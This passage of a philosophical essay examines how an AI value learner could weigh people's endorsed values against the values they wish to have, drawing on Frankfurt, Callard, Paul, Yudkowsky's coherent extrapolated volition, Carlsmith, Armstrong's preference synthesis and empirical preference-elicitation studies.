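Other people's demands can also make someone want to have a value. Callard discusses Jean Hampton's story of a teenager who wanted to be a clown. His parents discouraged him, so he went to MIT, worked with computers in Silicon Valley, took an MBA and earned a lot of money on Wall Street. Then one day he realised he might die without ever having gone to clown school, so he resigned and enrolled. Suppose that during his MBA he had told an assistant he wished he could get excited about finance. Under the desired-values rule, the assistant would have signed him up for investment seminars, whereas under the endorsement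 rule it would have kept helping him pursue clowning, which he had cared about all along.

Outside influence alone can't disqualify a want, though, because aspirants learning to love something depend on teachers and parents who already love it. Callard compares good help to steadying a child who is learning to ride a bicycle and gradually letting go. A value learner could therefore watch what happens as the pressure eases. Jane's want is probably her own if she keeps listening in the holidays, when no teacher is checking, but the banker's probably isn't his if he is only interested in finance while his parents are on the phone. Pressure can also suppress wants. Callard notes that people often have to struggle against the message that a kind of value is "not for you", and may have come to believe it themselves, so a value learner shouldn't conclude too much from the absence of a want.

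### Larry and the order of his desires

Shame is harder to detect, because it can outlast contact with the people who caused it. An online discussion of second-order desires gives the example of Larry, whose upbringing taught him that homosexuality is wrong. He is attracted to his friend Ted, finds the attraction repulsive and desperately wants to be rid of it. Suppose he also wants to desire women. The desired-values rule would have his assistant arrange dates with women, and the endorsement rule would give his attraction to Ted no weight. Like Huckleberry Finn, he would be better off with a learner that ignored his higher-order attitudes. Larry fits a prompt in the notes for a Pomona College class on Frankfurt, which is to think of someone who would be freer acting on their first-order desires than on their second-order ones.

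A learner that recorded only which desires people disown could not tell Larry from the unwilling addict. Perhaps the difference is that Larry wants to be rid of his attraction because he wants to do the right thing and wrongly believes the attraction is immoral. His wish would disappear if he stopped believing this. The addict's wish might disappear only if the drug stopped wrecking his health and plans. This distinction seems right, but a learner could use it only if someone had already given it a standard for acceptable values by which Larry's belief is wrong.

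It isn't clear which of Larry's attitudes is the higher-order one. One commenter reversed the case. Because of his upbringing, Larry feels disgust at the thought of sex with men, so he has a first-order desire to avoid it. But he likes Ted a lot, and he sometimes wishes that God were less harsh. That is a wish about God rather than about a desire, but Larry could just as easily wish to be free of the disgust. His higher-order attitude would then favour Ted, and under both rules the assistant should disregard the disgust. Larry's feelings need not differ between the two versions. A real Larry would quite likely have both wishes, and the one he mentions to his assistant may depend on who he thinks is listening.

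Callard gave Marshall a partial answer: nobody can become bad by aspiring, because aspiring means learning about value and "you cannot learn what is not the case". If there is nothing wrong with Larry's attraction, then he has no truth to learn by overcoming it, and he isn't an aspirant. But he may look like one, since a man on a programme that promises to make him heterosexual goes to classes, follows mentors, steels himself against temptation and pretends to enjoy dates.

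An assistant could ask Larry what draws him to the new desire. Jane can say that music seems worthwhile to her, even if she can't explain why, but Larry may be able to talk only about what he wants to escape. That would be a useful warning sign, although people who want to lose a prejudice may also talk mostly about what they want to leave behind.

Larry's case counts against acting as if he already had the desires he wants to have. It counts even more against helping him acquire them, because the assistant would then be using its skill to serve his shame. The assistant can still keep that possibility open, as long as it does the same for the desires he disowns, which means, for example, that it should not delete Ted's number.

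### Judging a value from the outside

Suppose Nora wants to care about her neighbours for their own sake, wants that concern to guide her, and feels no pressure from anyone. She could still be wrong to want it, because she has never cared about them and doesn't know what it would be like. The philosopher L. A. Paul's work on transformative experience explains why this ignorance matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, such an experience teaches people what something is like, which they could not have learned any other way, and also changes them, for instance by altering their core preferences or life goals. Falling in love for the first time tends to do both. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science takes a smaller example from Paul that involves only the learning. Nobody can learn how much they will like the taste of durian fruit from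 hearing that it smells of dead rats.

In the talk *The Transformative Experience*, Paul (2014) imagines that you have one chance to become a vampire. All your friends have already become vampires and say it is the best thing ever, but they are judging by preferences that you don't have yet. Paul argues that people can't make such a choice rationally in the usual way, by estimating how much they will value the result.

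If she is right, the target weights in the desired-values rule are unreliable. Nora can't say with any confidence how much a concern for her neighbours should count. The woman down the road who loves organising clean-ups is in much the same position as the vampires, because the change that gave her this concern may also have made her approve of it, as an upbringing that instils deference might. Collecting reports from a million contented users would not solve the problem, because their approval may have been produced in the same way.

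*Expecting the Unexpected* replies to Paul that new experiences resemble familiar ones. People therefore have partial knowledge of a new experience, often enough to assign probabilities to how desirable they would find it.

Small decisions like Owen's can support *Expecting the Unexpected*. He has never lost himself in a serious novel, but he has in films. Suppose he thinks he would be equally likely to want fiction to count for 6 or for 1 once he knew it well. The average is 3.5, which is more than the 3 he gives to his family, so the desired-values rule still favours the novel. If he is wrong, he has wasted an evening. The same reasoning is much shakier for a decision to have a child, because earlier experiences resemble parenthood less closely and a mistake is far more serious.

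Callard denies that people acquire a new value in a single leap. *Aspiration*, Thomason's review of her book, explains her view using parenthood. People who decide to become parents imagine it, try to learn about it and watch other people's children, and the moment when they say "let's go for it" is only one point in a longer change. By then they grasp some of the value of parenthood, and they grasp more as they go on. This is convincing for music, novels and neighbours, which people can try a little at a time, but becoming a parent involves one irreversible step, however gradual the rest may be. Callard also accepts that an aspirant can't be sure that she even wants the value until she is no longer an aspirant.

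Her answer makes it harder to defend acting as if a person already had the value. A music lover might enjoy five hours of Wagner, so a learner that followed the formula for $D$ could easily book them for Jane. Twenty minutes of Schubert with a friend, followed by dinner, would probably help her more. Helping Jane acquire the value is still defensible despite Paul's objection, if the help comes in small steps that she can judge and abandon. If a step would be irreversible, the assistant should do no more than keep the option open unless she asks.

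Callard contrasts help of this kind with medicine. A patient knows that she wants a cure and can leave the rest to her doctor, but an aspirant has to do the work herself because it consists of learning to grasp the value. If an assistant made Jane adore Mahler overnight, she would lose the months in which she might have discovered that she didn't want to. Callard thinks teachers can make a similar mistake by trying to plant the correct desires in their students. They can also go wrong by treating students as customers who already know what they want, which is roughly how the endorsement rule treats Jane. Callard would have teachers provide a supportive environment while students search for something they can't yet put into words.

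An assistant may find this easier with popular tastes than with unusual ones. Katsafanas points out that Callard's aspirants always have models to imitate, and an assistant could likewise learn from the many people who have come to love music. It would have much less evidence to learn from if someone wanted to appreciate something that nobody else values.

*Eros, Interest, and Partiality* argues that Callard's aspirants have no actual desire for what they pursue, only intellectual respect for it. That may be unfair to Callard, who gives them at least an inkling of its value, but it suggests that Jane's assistant should look for signs of actual desire. If Jane plays a slow movement again without a reminder, the help is probably working. If after a year of concerts she still admires music but has never wanted to hear a piece again, the assistant should ask her whether she wants to go on.

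## Whether idealising a person settles the choice

Jane can't tell yet how much music should matter to her, and Larry's wish to be different may rest on a mistake. A learner could ask what they would value if they knew more and had longer to think, rather than rely on their current attitudes. In an example from Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, someone asks you for orange juice, you find only lemonade in the fridge, and you bring the lemonade because they would want it if they knew what you know. This case is easy because the person isn't divided about what they want. When someone is divided, the designer has to say what counts as an improvement, and that can bring back the choice between endorsed and desired values.

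### Coherent extrapolated volition, clause by clause

The best-known proposal of this kind, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), concerns a superintelligent AI, which would be far more powerful than a household assistant. It argues that the AI should start by working out what humanity would want if it were improved in several ways. Yudkowsky's first example is Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so Fred's decision is for box A but his *volition* is for box B. For harder questions, the AI needs a procedure for inferring Fred's volition from facts about his mind. Yudkowsky leaves most of that procedure open and describes its aims in a series of clauses that he calls poetic.

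The first clause concerns what people would want if they "knew more". This covers the diamond, and it can change higher-order attitudes too. Suppose Owen disowns his interest in short videos only because he thinks they keep him awake, when the real cause is his evening coffee. If he knew that, he would stop objecting, and the endorsement rule would count the videos again. But Frankfurt's unwilling addict could know everything about his drug and still crave it and hate the craving. Correcting a belief also doesn't settle what should replace a preference based on it. *Being wrong in ethics* supposes that there is no God and considers a believer who longs to sing God's praises in heaven. It suggests breaking the longing into simpler parts. If these were gratitude and a wish for company, the learner would still have to decide how much each one mattered to the believer.

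Idealising people as if they "thought faster" mostly improves their choice of means. For example, Fred plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but after another week's thought he would prefer a simpler way to get it.

The next clause, "were more the people we wished we were", brings in desired values. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that his real motive is hatred, that he thinks hatred is never a good reason to kill, and that he hopes to grow into a being of pure energy who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition. This is more careful than taking Fred's wish to hate nobody at face value, because the AI predicts that the wish would grow stronger over the years, even after Fred stopped believing in beings of pure energy. The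 AI also predicts that a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by his plan, but this is weaker support, as Beth's approval of her implanted values was.

Arbital describes a similar improvement as more self-knowledge and some extra self-control, and adds that this raises the question of which parts of the self should control which others. The answer seems obvious for Fred, but giving more control to the part of Huckleberry Finn that wants to turn Jim in would be a disaster.

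People's values also depend on the people around them, so the AI should ask what they would want if they "had grown up farther together". Yudkowsky doesn't want it to predict what someone would become alone in a padded cell. He allows it to leave out some social influences that aren't worth extrapolating, such as trashy television. The AI's conclusion about Larry would depend heavily on whether it imagined him growing up further among the people who taught him to be ashamed or among friends who saw nothing to be ashamed of.

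Two further clauses, about wishes that converge and cohere, mainly concern how to combine the volitions of many people. Under them, the AI should also leave options open where the future depends on decisions people have not yet made, much as Owen's assistant might preserve his chance of coming to care about fiction.

Finally, the AI should extrapolate people "as we wish that extrapolated". A person's volition should include only the desires they would want included, so the AI checks whether Fred wants a desire counted before working out what his volition favours. The last clause, about interpretation, lets the procedure rewrite or replace itself if people would want that. Under both clauses, higher-order attitudes govern the method as well as the result.

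### How order and weight change the result

Suppose Larry thinks his attraction to Ted is wrong partly because he believes that gay men are always miserable. If the AI corrects this belief first, he may stop wishing to be different, and making him more like the person he wishes he were would then leave the attraction alone. If the AI first makes him more like the person he wishes he were, it removes the attraction, and he may feel that he has lost nothing when he later learns that his belief was false.

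Each of these improved Larrys could approve of the procedure that produced him, so requiring the procedure to be consistent under reflection doesn't settle which of them to follow. Asking Larry which desires he wants to include doesn't help much either. Today's Larry would exclude his attraction, and the AI can't ask an improved Larry until it has decided how to improve him. Yudkowsky accepts that different starting definitions might lead to different self-consistent results, but thinks they might also all lead to much the same one.

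The weight of a clause matters as well as its place in the order. Suppose an assistant moves each of Owen's current weights, $c_i$, some fraction $m$ of the way towards the weight he wants it to have, $t_i$:

$$w_i=c_i+m\,(t_i-c_i)$$

He wants the value he places on videos to fall from 5 to 0, on family to stay at 3, and on fiction to rise from 0.5 to 4. If $m$ is below 0.4, the assistant puts on the videos. If $m$ is between 0.4 and about 0.71, it recommends an evening with his family, as the endorsement rule does. Above that, it recommends the novel, as the desired-values rule does. The phrase "more the person he wished he were" fits all three recommendations because it doesn't specify $m$.

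Yudkowsky suggests that an improved self's views should have less force the harder they would be to explain to the present person and the less predictable they are. Recommendations should lose force faster than warnings. If there were an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves would prize cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp, he thinks this would probably be a good reason to stop people destroying cheesecakes, but perhaps not to fill our lives with them. On the same principle, Owen's assistant might use an $m$ of 0.9 for reductions and 0.5 for increases. Videos would then count for 0.5, fiction for 2.25 and family for 3, so he would spend the evening with his family. This asymmetry moves the result towards the endorsement rule, which can lower weights but never raise them. Later in the essay, however, Yudkowsky makes his rules about influence optional, because he worries that they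 would make a poor starting procedure too hard to change.

Yudkowsky also warns against using long extrapolations in everyday life. A friend shouldn't act on a guess about Fred's volition that Fred would reject after hearing the argument, because people extrapolate badly and are too ready to interfere with others for their own good. He thinks a superintelligence needs different precautions, but a shopping assistant is probably more like the friend.

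### Advice from an improved self

An improved self's wants may not suit the actual person. If Jane knew everything about music, she would have no use for her class. The philosopher Peter Railton, whose theory Arbital lists among the closest antecedents of extrapolated volition, avoids this problem by treating the improved self as an adviser. He counts what the improved self would want the actual self to want in the actual self's circumstances.

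In Railton's example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. He is dehydrated but doesn't know it, and milk would be hard for him to digest. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear liquids. Similarly, a Jane who had come to adore Wagner could remember how long five hours once seemed to her and recommend the twenty minutes of Schubert.

It's less clear what the adviser should aim for. The Wagner-loving Jane might want her younger self to have a good evening by the younger Jane's standards, or to become a music lover as soon as possible. The first aim is close to the endorsement rule and the second to the desired-values rule. Under Railton's theory, the adviser decides between them, and her answer is likely to reflect how she turned out. If Jane had instead learned everything about music and decided it wasn't for her, she might advise her younger self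 to drop the class.

David Sobel doubts that a single adviser could know all the lives a person might lead. The experience of living in a strict religious community may depend on never having known anything else, so someone who has sampled a hundred other lives can't know that life from the inside. If she tries the lives one after another, the earlier ones will affect how she experiences the later ones. Making her forget each life before the next would prevent this, but she would eventually have to remember them all to compare them.

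Connie Rosati questions the adviser's authority. Information affects people differently depending on what they are like, and taking in so much of it would change a person's character. The original person might therefore have no reason to accept the adviser's opinion. This matters less for Lonnie, who needs only one medical fact, than for Jane, who is asking what sort of person to become.

### Many ways to improve a person

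Joe Carlsmith develops a broader version of this worry, although he is sympathetic to idealisation. He holds, as something like a best guess, that what is valuable for someone depends on what an idealised version of them would value. But many procedures could do the idealising. A machine's goal might be written in one known place, so that its designers could make the machine cleverer without changing the goal, whereas people have a tangle of beliefs, habits and wants. And if the result of idealisation is supposed to determine what a person's values are, nobody can check the procedure against those values beforehand.

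Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This version wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light, but can explain their point to the original Carlsmith only by comparing it to happiness and abstract jazz. Carlsmith could instead make a world of happy puppies, whose appeal he can see. He isn't sure whether his galaxy-sized self understands something precious or has become an alien.

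A smaller example is a novel that contains no falsehoods or obvious errors of logic but turns most of its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert her too, and has to decide whether her idealised self should read it. She now considers it brainwashing, but after reading it she would think it had shown her a better way to live. Arbital proposes using conditions that people would endorse to distinguish valid arguments from things that merely change their minds, such as spiralling patterns that hack the brain. But the altruist and the egoist she would become might endorse different conditions.

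According to Carlsmith, someone could try to justify a procedure in three ways:

- Without appeal to the person's attitudes. Full information is the best candidate, because a person who has it isn't missing anything about the world. But facts alone don't settle a conflict between what someone wants and what they want to want.
- By the person's actual attitudes. These may conflict about procedures as well, and this option puts a person's present views about method beyond criticism. It also lets a desire about desires overrule other desires, which needs the same defence that Watson demanded of Frankfurt.
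- By the person's idealised attitudes. This is circular unless the designer has already chosen an idealisation. A procedure can also approve of itself too easily, since brainwashing could turn Carlsmith into someone devoted to paperclips who was grateful for the brainwashing.

Adding more checks doesn't end the problem. If ten copies of a person reflect for a thousand years, one can ask why not use a hundred copies or a billion years. Carlsmith concludes that some choices along the way must create a person's values rather than discover them. He also thinks people may reject their idealised selves, even if every procedure leads to the same one. A designer who sets a learner to use ten copies and a thousand years therefore makes an evaluative choice for its users.

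Carlsmith himself offers the best reply, which is that the idealisation procedures may mostly converge, and may agree about a lot even if they don't. Hardly any plausible idealised version of him, for example, would want to torture cats or spend its life eating bricks. The phrase "what she would want if she understood" can be useful despite being vague, just as there are bald people even though nobody can say exactly where baldness begins.

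An assistant could apply this reply by comparing several idealisations. If five procedures all predict that Nora would want to stop smoking, their agreement is better evidence than her complaint on one bad morning. If three favour the street clean-up and two favour the film, the assistant has learned that the choice for her Saturday is unsettled. This is a sensible use of idealisation, but it works best where the two rules already agree, as they do about Nora's smoking but not about her Saturday.

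People who already know what they care about also have more to lose by waiting for convergence than people with few convictions do. One reader of Carlsmith's argument pointed out that someone with settled convictions may lose something worth fighting for if she defers to a procedure she barely understands. She could instead choose a more cautious procedure that fills in what she is unsure of and leaves her convictions alone.

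### Armstrong's synthesis of preferences

In his research agenda, Stuart Armstrong tries to avoid relying on a distant, improved version of the person. He aims to construct one utility function from the preferences a person has at about one time. He chooses a utility function because he expects it to stay stable if an AI modifies itself. He wants the result to be adequate and does not claim that it is uniquely correct.

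Armstrong starts from *partial preferences*, which are comparisons people make in their mental models of a situation while holding other things constant. Examples include wishing to be rich instead of poor, or not wanting to walk down an alley for fear of a mugger. He looks inside these models because behaviour alone can't establish what someone wants, even if the learner favours simple explanations. He admits that treating these comparisons as preferences is an assumption he has chosen. Since people have few of them in mind at any moment, the AI fills the gaps with short hypothetical questions. It avoids long chains of persuasion, which could create new preferences.

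It then combines what it has found. In outline:

1. It uses preferences about the method of combination to adjust the method.
2. It combines the highest-level meta-preferences and uses the result to raise or lower the weights of the preferences below them.
3. It repeats this down the levels, with each meta-preference affecting only what lies below it.
4. It groups similar ordinary preferences, extends them to new situations and combines them by weight.

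Armstrong's earlier model gave higher-order preferences strict precedence. In this one, a weak meta-preference need not overrule a strong ordinary preference, so a vague wish to meet some formal standard may leave someone's love for a particular person intact. Owen's faint wish to lose interest in videos would lower their weight, but not necessarily to zero, while his wish to care more about fiction would raise fiction's weight. The scheme therefore blends the two rules, and the strength of his meta-preferences plays the same role as $m$.

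Preferences about what sort of person to be may need to be combined differently. Suppose Owen wants to be both a good father and a reader. One plan for the month scores 9 for fatherhood and 1 for reading, and another scores 5 and 4. Adding the scores favours the first plan, by 10 to 9. Armstrong suggests that for such *identity preferences* the AI might instead use a smoothed version of the minimum, which puts most weight on the least satisfied preference. The plain minimum favours the second plan, by 4 to 1. He also wonders whether disowning an identity preference should only make it less important, because it may still be a key part of who the person is. That would fit Killmister's Woody Allen character, who finds his neuroses unjustified but regards them as his own.

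Under Armstrong's agenda, the AI corrects a person's factual errors but not their bad values. If someone wants to date a particular person only because he wrongly thinks it would make him happy and respected, the AI serves his wish for happiness and respect and steers him away from the relationship. But Armstrong accepts that a selfish or bigoted person would get a selfish or bigoted utility function. A person's wish to have the values that Yudkowsky's procedure would produce can count as a meta-preference, but those values don't count directly, because Armstrong considers the conditions the procedure imagines too far from ordinary life.

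Armstrong acknowledges the designer's role. He compares his starting method to giving an AI a racing car with four wheels, a cockpit and a motor, and letting the AI finish the design. People's meta-preferences can change the method if they are strong enough, but the designer decides how strong they must be. Preferences that refer to themselves remain a problem. For instance, someone may reject any account of her values because a machine produced it.

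### Ignorant and confident meta-preferences

This scheme uses people's own meta-preferences to settle their final preferences. One critic of an earlier sketch feared that it would lock in people's values before anyone had worked out how to do philosophy well. The critic would worry less about relying on the philosopher William MacAskill's meta-preferences, but thought many people's seemed terrible. If there are moral truths to discover, relying on such meta-preferences might mean that those truths shape only a small part of the future. The critic thought that avoiding this might require a kind of paternalism about how people do philosophy.

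Armstrong replied that in those cases he would give more weight to people's preferences than to their meta-preferences. He recognised that ignorant but confident meta-preferences were a separate problem, and said he was working on it. He also doubted that the kind of moral truth the critic had in mind exists, but was willing to defer to a moral theory if someone gave compelling reasons for it.

Shifting the weight in this way would help Huck but harm the unwilling addict, so the AI has to know which kind of case it faces. It can't tell from their confidence, since both may be sure of themselves. Checking people's factual beliefs would catch some errors, such as Larry's belief about gay men, but perhaps not Huck's view of what he owes to slaveholders. To count Huck's view or Larry's shame as an error, a designer would have to supply a moral standard.

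People's own meta-preferences sometimes allow correction. *Conditional meta preferences* points out that many of them are conditional, such as wanting to accept a philosophical position if someone produces a very convincing argument for it, or wanting to abandon a cause if it leads to disaster. A learner that recorded these conditions would lock in less. Other people want to keep believing something whatever the evidence, unless their friends turn against it.

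Armstrong's guard against manipulation limits how much these conditions can help. Under the agenda, a conditional meta-preference counts only if a short stream of information would meet its condition. Nora might say she would want to care more about her neighbours if she spent a year among them and found that they mattered to her. A year is much too long, so the rule that protects her from gradual persuasion also excludes an ordinary way of coming to value something.

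*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* raises another doubt about the agenda's reliance on meta-preferences. People often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if an AI acted on them. Adding layers of such reasoning therefore makes the result less trustworthy. The agenda also repeatedly relies on people's isolated judgements, whereas an explicit model of the whole person might keep the results consistent.

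### Modelling people as they want to be modelled

Charlie Steiner starts from the idea that people have no exact set of true preferences for a learner to find. There are many ways to model a person, and different models attribute different values to them. The learner's task is to model people as they want to be modelled.

In his sketch, the AI produces a huge number of predictive models, each of which includes a claim about what the person values. It scores them using examples that people have labelled as good and a set of starting rules, which might reward accuracy and simplicity. It then looks at what the favoured models imply about how the person wants the AI to model them, changes the scoring rules slightly to fit, and repeats the process.

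Steiner's example is a smoker. A model on which he wants cigarettes may predict his behaviour well, but he wants others to regard his smoking as an addiction and not as one of his true preferences. The same would apply to Nora. On one model, she values smoking and complains about it out of habit. On another, she has an addiction she would like to be rid of. Both predict that she will buy cigarettes this week and grumble about them. If the starting rules give the first model a score of 0.6 and the second 0.4, her wish about how the assistant should see her might make the scores equal, and another round might put the second ahead.

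Scoring models on accuracy alone would be a mistake. According to *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong’s “Research Agenda v0.9”*, human values appear only in a narrow range of levels of description, more abstract than biology and less abstract than population statistics. With enough computing power, an AI that learned only to predict might describe Nora in terms of nicotine and nerve cells, and that description need not include her wish that she didn't smoke. The designer therefore has to favour models that use concepts closer to her own.

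The proposal lets the learner revise the designer's first guess about Nora, but that guess still matters. The first round determines which of her remarks are treated as preferences about how the AI should model her, and the size of each revision affects the final result. Steiner's open questions include which judgements about bias and true preference should go into the starting conditions, and how higher-order preferences should change the procedure.

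People may also want to look better than they want to be. Owen might like his assistant to model him as a lover of serious fiction because it flatters him, even though he doesn't want to read any. If the assistant treated this as a value he wants to have, it would plan his evenings around novels. To avoid that mistake, it would have to determine whether he would still want to care about fiction if nobody, including the assistant, ever knew.

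## How a learner could find out what a person endorses or wants to value

Both rules require a learner to find out people's attitudes towards their own values. Behaviour is the easiest evidence to collect. Owen's assistant doesn't need to ask him anything to count the evenings he spends on short videos, but the count would be the same whether he was glad to like the videos, had never thought about it, or hated how much he liked them.

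### What behaviour leaves open

Even simple choices can misrepresent what someone wants. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, describes a test in which a child sees one tray with five treats and another with two, and receives the treats from the tray she doesn't point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats and so get two, although they understand the rule. A learner that took their choices at face value would conclude they prefer fewer treats. The researchers who ran the test did not report how the children reacted, but Sotala presumes they weren't very happy and wouldn't have liked being modeled as wanting fewer treats.

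The children can't stop themselves from pointing at the treats they want, but they don't disown that desire. Frankfurt's unwilling addict gets the drug he reaches for, but wishes he didn't want it. A record of choices doesn't show this difference, even though a helpful assistant would get the child her five treats and keep the drug away from the addict.

Sotala thinks the distinction neuroscience draws between wanting and liking might help. The two depend on different processes in the brain, and some interventions suppress one without affecting the other. He tentatively suggests that a value learner should focus on what people like, since a want without any liking may be closer to a compulsion. If Owen scrolled for two hours without enjoying it, a learner that could measure liking would detect this. But if he enjoyed every minute, it would miss his wish to be rid of the habit. It would also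 steer Jane away from symphonies, which she doesn't like yet.

A person's false beliefs can also mislead a learner. In an example from *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains it. A learner that knows he hates anchovies can guess that he made a mistake. The paper also proposes inferring values from other values. If Miriam gets a flu jab, she probably values being vaccinated, and therefore probably values not having the flu.

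This method could help with attitudes that people have never expressed. If Helen wants to treat her applicants fairly, a learner might work out that she would reject the weight she gives to English-sounding surnames. But the learner would be tracing how the values a person already has serve one another, so it would not discover Nora's wish to care about her neighbours for their own sake, which need not serve anything else she values.

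### Why more observation does not help

In each of these cases, the learner needs to know or assume something in advance. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this is unavoidable. They divide an account of a person into two parts. A reward function $R$ scores what the person could do in each situation. A planner $p$ turns those scores into actions, and includes all the person's biases and lapses. Together they produce the person's policy $\pi$, which specifies what the person does in every situation:

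$$p(R)=\pi$$

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner knows the policy perfectly, so observing more behavior wouldn't help it. It still can't work out the reward function, because for any policy $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner produces $\pi$ from that reward function. A planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs $\pi$ is enough to prove this. If Owen had such a planner, he would watch videos whatever he valued, so watching them would be no evidence of his values.

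Other planners cause the same problem, even if that one seems contrived. Suppose Owen can watch videos or read a novel, and he always watches videos. Two accounts fit his behavior equally well.

| | Score for videos | Score for novel | How he chooses | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First account | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest score | Watches videos |
| Second account | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest score | Watches videos |

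In the second account, Owen dislikes videos and reliably does the opposite of what he wants. Nobody would believe this, but it predicts his evenings perfectly. The same construction works for anyone. Let $-p$ be the planner that treats each reward function as $p$ would treat its negative. Then

$$(-p)(-R)=p(R)=\pi$$

so every account of a person has a counterpart in which all the person's values are reversed.

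Preferring simple explanations wouldn't help a learner avoid such accounts. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an account. Reversing the signs adds very little to the program, so the reversed account is about as simple as the original. The account with the planner that ignores Owen's values is at least as simple, because it needs hardly anything beyond a description of his policy. No full account of Owen can be much shorter than that description, since it must contain enough information to work out the policy.

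A sensible account of Owen would probably be longer, because it would also have to include how far his choices fall short of what he wants. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of those people would have to include the size of the effect and explain why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is mostly qualitative, as they acknowledge, since nobody has a complete and sensible account of a person to measure.

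A wrong guess can be very costly. Whatever a learner decides to do, some reward function is compatible with everything it has observed and makes its regret at least half as large as the worst possible. (Regret is the difference between the best result the learner could have achieved and the one it did achieve.)

Owen's assistant has to decide between two more plausible accounts. In one, he gives videos a weight of 5 and chooses what he likes best. In the other, he gives videos no weight and fiction a weight of 4, but after work he chooses whatever takes the least effort to start. Both predict that he will watch videos tonight. Owen says he wishes he had no interest in videos, but this doesn't show which account is right, because the remark also fits the first account if his friends all complain about their phones and he likes to join in.

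To choose between such accounts, a learner needs an assumption about someone's values or rationality that it can't derive from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a *normative assumption*. For example, a designer might have the learner assume that a desire isn't one of a person's values if the person calmly disowns it, which moves the learner towards the endorsement rule. If the learner also assumes that something is one of a person's values when the person calmly wishes to care about it, the learner moves towards the desired-values rule.

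The theorem leaves open whether people's attitudes can be known. People constantly judge one another's preferences and lapses, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. A learner with similar assumptions could perhaps understand Owen as well as a friend does, but somebody would have to supply those assumptions.

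### Asking people to reflect

A learner can ask people what they endorse or want to value, if it assumes that they usually mean what they say. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a system that does this through conversation. They think people often construct their preferences when they meet a new situation, so asking only for labels may not be enough.

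Users of their system first comment on a few varied examples of an agent's behaviour in terms of some value, such as respect. A language model then suggests which features of the behaviour they may be relying on and which others might matter. Users who change their minds can go back over the examples. Next, the system picks the new example for which its judgement is least certain and requests comments on it. The whole conversation then serves as the instructions for a personal reward model, a language model that judges further behaviour on the user's behalf.

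In the first of two studies, 21 people from the University of Waterloo considered whether an agent was behaving respectfully as it picked apples on a grid divided into orchards with different owners. After the reflective dialogue, each participant labelled 50 scenarios. The personal models achieved a balanced accuracy of 68 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for a similar system without the dialogue. Random guessing would score about 50 per cent. In the second study, nine participants decided whom a self-driving car should put at risk. The personal models were right 65 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent without reflection, but with so few participants the 95 per cent interval for the improvement is wide, from 4 to 27 percentage points.

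The participants disagreed a lot about respect, using 12 different features between them. One participant cared only whether the agent stayed in its own part of the grid, while three others each used seven features. A small neural network trained on everyone's labels did no better than chance, which is a good reason to learn about people individually. But conversation wasn't always the best way to do so. In the car study, networks that learned from 30 of a participant's own labels reached 79 per cent, compared with 65 per cent from conversation, although the conversation used only six examples.

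Blair and colleagues measured how people apply a value when they think about it. This is close to what Watson would have a learner look for, and it could help the learner serve an endorsed value more accurately. But the participants did not say whether they wanted to hold the value or wished they cared about anything else, so the results don't favour either rule. The system's suggestions also changed some participants' definitions of respect before they labelled the test scenarios, so part of the system's advantage may come from predicting judgements it had helped to shape.

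A designer could adapt the method by changing the questions. Owen's assistant could show him how he spent last week's evenings and ask which of his motives he was glad to have acted on. It could then describe kinds of evenings he has never tried and ask whether he would like to become someone who enjoyed them. The answers would be relevant to both rules, but they would be harder to check than labels, because Owen can't easily look at twenty examples of himself as a keen reader.

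### Judging which values are wiser

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) came closer to asking what people think they should value. They define a value in terms of what a person pays attention to when choosing, and exclude anything that matters only as a means. If you are looking for a restaurant where you can catch up with an old friend, you might check that it is open and that it is intimate enough for a proper conversation. Only the intimacy counts as a value, because it reflects something you cherish about friendship.

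Klingefjord and colleagues recruited 500 Americans representative of the country in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three difficult requests to a chatbot, such as a request for advice from a Christian girl considering an abortion. The language model GPT-4 then interviewed participants about what the chatbot should consider in its answer. If they replied with a slogan, GPT-4 could ask what good thing the slogan was meant to protect, or ask about a time when they had lived by the value. It then wrote a card describing the value, and participants could edit the card.

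In the second stage, participants read stories, also written by GPT-4, about fictional people who moved from one value to another, and judged whether those people had become wiser. When a majority agreed that a move made someone wiser in a given context, the researchers drew an arrow between the two values. The resulting *moral graph* contained 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small loop. When participants saw where their own values had ended up, 89 per cent thought the position was fair.

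Here, one value is "wiser" than another in a given context if a person who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the other. The wiser value might clarify what was important about the other, or balance it with other things that matter. For example, participants thought it wiser to help users articulate their own understanding than to give them a bulleted list of viewpoints.

The interview is meant to find values that participants recognise as their own and regard as part of living well. This is close to strong endorsement, so the interview would probably miss many things Owen likes but has never thought about. The judgements of wisdom are more like desired values, since people can recognise a value as wiser before they live by it. But they don't have to want it for themselves. Owen might think that someone who came to love Sanskrit had become wiser and still not want to love it too.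 Participants were also considering how a chatbot should answer a stranger rather than what they would want to guide their own lives.

The definition of wisdom would exclude some desired values. If Jane comes to love music, she will still need her other values, so her new love doesn't replace anything. Similarly, Nora's care for her neighbours need not be a better version of her fondness for films. An assistant could learn from a moral graph which of two ways of being a good neighbour people consider wiser, but perhaps not whether Nora should spend her Saturday on her street or at the cinema.

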